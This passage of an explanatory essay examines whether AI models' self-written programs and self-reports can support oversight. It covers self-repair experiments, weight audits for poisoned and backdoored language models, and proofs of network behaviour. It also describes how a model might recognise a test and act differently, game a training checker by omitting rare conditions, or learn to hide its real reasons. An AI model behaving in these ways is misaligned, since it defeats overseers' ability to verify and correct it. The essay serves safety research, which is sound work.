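| The copy's corrupt weights are in early layers | Activations that grew with depth | No |
| Layer 30's MLP output matrix has a weight 1,397 times the median | Measurement of the weights | Yes, and this matrix caused the failure |
| The corruption affects nearly all layers | The same measurements | No, only one matrix was corrupt |
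| Its own reasoning is sound, but it doesn't know when to stop | A report that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens and 96% of the rest were correct | Partly |
| Weakening one direction in layer 8 helps it finish | Activations and tests of the edit | Probably, but the effect was small |

The model's repair limited extreme weights in the layer-30 matrix and in 19 others, which it included mostly because of its mistaken idea about early layers. The repair raised the copy's accuracy on new problems from 0 to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied the parts of the repair separately, the change to layer 30 alone brought accuracy to 55 per cent, and the changes to the other 19 matrices alone left the copy broken. This confirms that the model had identified the cause, and shows that its mistake about early layers made the repair worse.

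The claim about sound reasoning describes behaviour and is based on figures the report had supplied, but it goes further than those figures support. The answers that finish within the limit are probably for easier problems, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence about the answers that don't finish.

The layer-8 claim comes closest to a statement about the model's own mechanism. The model compared its activations on 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't, then removed 5 per cent of the difference from two matrices. The edit did better on all three of the model's tests, but accuracy on new problems rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain, 6.6 points, came in a later session, when the model added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every linear-attention layer. That result doesn't show that any particular layer caused the model's trouble.

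The smaller models had the same access to their own weights and did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits after it solved nothing in its own tests, but the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although they tested only one family of models. Larger models seem to have been better at running experiments. The largest took measurements before it edited, and usually dropped an edit when a test went badly.

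None of this requires privileged access, since another model could have used the same files, test results and recorded activations. The model's claim about layer 30 does meet a version of the third standard, because damage to a different layer would have produced a different measurement. But the model learned about the damage through a Python session, not through any internal knowledge of itself.

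Finding a fault also requires far less understanding than stating an algorithm. A weight 1,397 times the median stands out whatever its matrix computes, just as a line of random characters stands out in a program written in an unfamiliar language. Similarly, Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could often pick out deliberately poisoned language models but never correctly describe the poisoning. In the repaired copy, the model restored most of the accuracy, but the values in the eight damaged rows bear no relation to the original ones, and the model didn't say what those rows had been for.

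## Whether self-written programs could support oversight

People who decide whether to deploy an AI system mostly have to judge it by how it behaves in tests. A program containing the system's algorithm could give them more evidence. They could run the program instead of the network, learn from it and make the decisions themselves, or keep the network and use the program to check it. A program good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another.

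### Replacing the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. They think networks are powerful because gradient descent can train them, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. People would specify precisely what the software must and must not do. AI systems would then write the software and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof.

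They describe two ways to recover the algorithm a network implements. The network could explain itself, as a physicist can write equations for falling objects without knowing how her own brain predicts where a ball will land. Alternatively, a second AI could read the network's weights. They worry that full self-explanation may require a system at least as capable as a person, so the method might arrive too late to help control such systems.

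*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) treats replacing networks with verified code as one option within a broader programme. The systems it describes have a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users and the weather, and the specification would include traffic rules. The verifier can also check each output individually, without an account of how the AI produced it.

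A program that replaces the network doesn't have to match it, just as a physicist's equations don't have to describe her neurons to be useful. The program only has to meet the specification and do the task well.

### Learning from the network

Evan Hubinger describes a proposal called microscope AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model only to predict data, then study what it has learned and use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. The model never acts in the world. This might be enough for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but not for controlling a robot or for decisions too numerous to involve a person each time.

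For this purpose, a statement has to be true of the world and understandable to people. The dark-matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted would be ideal, even though it didn't match the network on unfamiliar data.

Microscope AI also requires evidence that the model only makes predictions and isn't searching for outputs that would achieve some goal. A faithful program could help provide that evidence, since a search procedure should be visible in the code. But prediction and search may not be clearly distinct, because a model that can predict the best action for someone else probably has to run some kind of search to find it.

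### Checking a network that stays in use

Developers could also treat a network's statement as evidence alongside tests and monitoring. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that self-reports could give researchers hypotheses to investigate, and that training might help models report dangerous influences on their choices, such as a motive to gain power. Atkinson and colleagues point out that people can't easily check a model's claims about itself when its outputs are too long or complicated to follow, when the behaviour is too rare to observe reliably, or when the claim concerns purely internal reasoning.

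A network's account of its own algorithm can be useful for oversight even if it is incomplete, as long as it catches some problems that other checks miss. But it must be true of the running network, including its rare behaviour. The correlation of 0.74 that GPT-4o reached after training on reports might be good enough to flag a decision for review, but not to certify that the model ignores a forbidden factor.

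### How much testing can rule out

The simplest check is to run the program and the network on the same inputs. For example, the Python versions of Astra's Breakout network chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested.

Suppose a program and a network disagree on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs all miss the disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. If a tester finds no disagreement, the largest $p$ still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

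$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 49,189 inputs, this gives about 0.006 per cent, or one input in 16,400. The calculation assumes that the inputs were drawn independently from the situations that matter. Successive states of a game resemble each other, so if the tested states came from whole games, the true limit is looser.

Suppose the network does something harmful on one input in a billion. A test of 49,189 random inputs has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including such an input. To bound the rate at one in a billion, the tester would need three billion inputs without a disagreement. A service that handled a billion requests a day would receive such an input about once a day, and an attacker who knew the input could trigger the harmful behavior at will.

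Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, we can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. By the formula above, this conclusion has only 63 per cent confidence, and the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three failures per million miles. Even that limit may stop applying if conditions change, for instance if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

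Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Testing can still find real faults, but a clean result is little evidence of how the system behaves on inputs that someone has chosen to be hard to find.

A written program makes testing more efficient. If the code contains an `if` statement, a tester can choose inputs that satisfy the condition and inputs that don't, instead of relying on random inputs to cover both cases. This works only for conditions the program includes.

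### Interventions and substitution

Interventions inside the network can reveal behaviour that random inputs would miss. If the program identifies a unit as the detector for a rare phrase, a tester can switch that unit on without using the phrase and see what the network does. The tester has to decide in advance which activations stand for which variables, to avoid overly flexible alignment maps.

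A tester can also replace part of the network with the code that describes it and run the rest as usual. If performance holds up, the developer could leave the code in place, which would make part of the working system readable. The tester has to try deleting that part too, because the network may do nearly as well without it, as Hayes and colleagues found for many attention heads on question-answering tests. Like any other test, substitution measures performance only on a limited set of inputs.

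### Proofs about the network itself

Proof avoids sampling, but a proof about an extracted program does not cover the network it came from. Michaud and colleagues, for example, verified the binary adder they extracted, not theAI network itself. A proof about a network that stays in use has to start from the network's weights.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for 151 tiny transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the answer. On the input 12, 40, 38, 7, the number 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38 and 92 per cent of the total, so the network answers 40.

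Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result can't exceed the network's true accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, which include these three:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
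| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, so its guarantee equals the true accuracy. The cubic proof checks only certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, because these one-layer networks must be right on the other inputs if they are right on those. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Because small numbers get little attention, the sub-cubic proof treats all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assumes the worst case for them.

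Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, mostly because they take the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose two parts both add to the correct answer's lead, and both depend on the same number $y$. When $y$ is 1 they add 0 and 10, and when $y$ is 2 they add 10 and 0. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's minimum separately guarantees only 0, because it allows $y$ to be 1 for one part and 2 for the other. Gross and colleagues recover some of this loss by moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part before taking the minimum, which restores the full 10 in this example. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

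Better explanations tended to give tighter guarantees. Some proofs simplify the network's table of attention scores to a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge mechanistic accounts, takes up the idea and describes a verifier program that receives the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Someone could then grade a model's account of itself by how tight a bound it allows and how short the proof is, without having to trust the model.

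It is unclear whether the method can work on large networks. Even a good explanation leaves small errors that look like noise, and anyone writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

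A guarantee about average accuracy also doesn't rule out rare failures. The cubic proof leaves 4.69 per cent of inputs uncertified, about 787,000 of the 16.8 million, and a hidden trigger could be among them. To rule out a trigger, a proof has to cover every input or show that nothing harmful can happen on those it doesn't certify.

### Audits from weights alone

If a model could read the trigger directly from the weights, nobody would have to find it by testing. Goworek and colleagues tested this with two language models of 190 million parameters, one clean and one poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra both sets of weights as text and told it that one model was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but not run code. In other trials, it had to compare two adapters for a different model and pick out the malicious one.

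| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by further training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter for lying or running a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

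The last column treats the runs as independent, although they reused a few models. Goworek and colleagues agree that 7 out of 10 is not good evidence of anything better than chance.

Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that a few special tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text, had trained embeddings in one model and apparently untrained ones in the other. It wrongly took these tokens to be the trigger. The trained embeddings were probably left by the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned by further training, Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

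As code, the poisoning would take two lines:

```
if keyword in prompt:
    write_gibberish()
```

Astra detected something unusual in the weights but recovered neither line. It also had a clean model for comparison and the information that one of the two was poisoned, advantages that an auditor of a new system usually would not have. But it had no calculation tools, which Goworek and colleagues hope would improve the results. For now, such an audit could help an investigator decide which of two models to examine first, but not what to look for.

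### What a program leaves out

A self-written program can match the network on every tested input and still omit a condition that matters for oversight, either because the model has no access to that condition or because training rewarded the model for leaving it out.

The harm from such an omission depends on how the program is used. If the program replaces the network, a backdoor missing from the program disappears when the developer switches the network off. If the network keeps running, the backdoor remains and the program gives false reassurance. With microscope AI, an omission does less harm because people only miss something the model had learned, unless the omitted part is a search for ways to achieve a goal.

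Compact proofs partly address the problem of omissions, because they assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out. If a program fails to describe an important component, the proof gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This only helps if a complete program would give a strong guarantee. If noise makes every guarantee trivial, overseers can't use the guarantees to tell a complete program from one with a serious omission.

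Developers could also ask a second model that had no part in the first one's training to write a program from the same weights, then investigate where the two programs differ. This would catch omissions that only one model makes, but not a condition that neither can find. In Goworek and colleagues' audits, the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B also failed to find any triggers.

### Training against a checker

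Developers who want better programs will probably reward models for writing programs that pass some check. Training then favours any program that passes, even if it misdescribes the model's algorithm. If the check uses the same 1,000 inputs every time, a program that stores the 1,000 answers will pass. Fresh random inputs prevent this, but they will almost never meet a condition that applies to one input in a billion. A program that omits the condition therefore scores as well as one that includes it, and scores higher if the reward also favours short programs.

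Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem remains when humans are the judges. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that a model trained to win approval may produce ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be bad. If the faults take a long time to appear, the training will seem to work better than it does. The same paper also suggests that a model rewarded for helping a person do well at a task could be easier to oversee, because it has to learn to present its information clearly.

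One remedy is to keep some checks out of training. Atkinson and colleagues compare the weights behind a model's choices with the weights behind its reports. Their method could be one of these checks if it becomes accurate enough to judge a single model. Nobody has tested whether it would still work on models trained to score well on it.

Plunkett and colleagues are more optimistic about training. Many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could teach the models to hide their real reasons. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training models to describe their internal operations could make written reasoning more faithful without that risk. This is plausible for their experiment, because they chose the correct answers in advance. But when the correct answer is unknown and an imperfect check determines the reward, training could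 again teach models to hide their real reasons.

It is much harder to get a false statement past a proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. Training would then favour programs that exploit gaps in the specification, so the specification has to rule out everything people want to avoid.

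### Programs too long to read

An exact program for a large network might run to millions of lines, and even a short one can be hard to understand. This may not matter much if the program is meant to replace the network, because people have to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the program or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

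Finding a proof is harder than checking one. The number of possible proofs doubles with each additional bit of length, so there are about a million possible 20-bit proofs. If the proof splits into two independent 10-bit halves, there are only 2,048 candidates. Good programmers organise code into small functions partly for this reason, and an extracted program with a similar structure would be easier to verify. A program that mirrors a tangled network might lack this structure.

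Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But their argument doesn't limit how long the proof can be. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of ten tokens, so a proof that checks them one by one is too long to be practical.

The specification is easy to write for addition, but not for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens when someone follows it, so the proof needs a world model and is only as reliable as that model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if $\epsilon$ is one in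 a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a realistic, highly capable system safe. Such a proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and Goertzel suspects it would work only for imaginary systems with impossible amounts of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest starting with devices that have simple specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens. Developers can specify safe driving for a self-driving car as a whole without defining what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian.

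None of this helps microscope AI when the programs are long, because people have to understand what the model has learned before they can use that knowledge. They would need a summary of the program, and a summary can leave out an important condition just as the program can.
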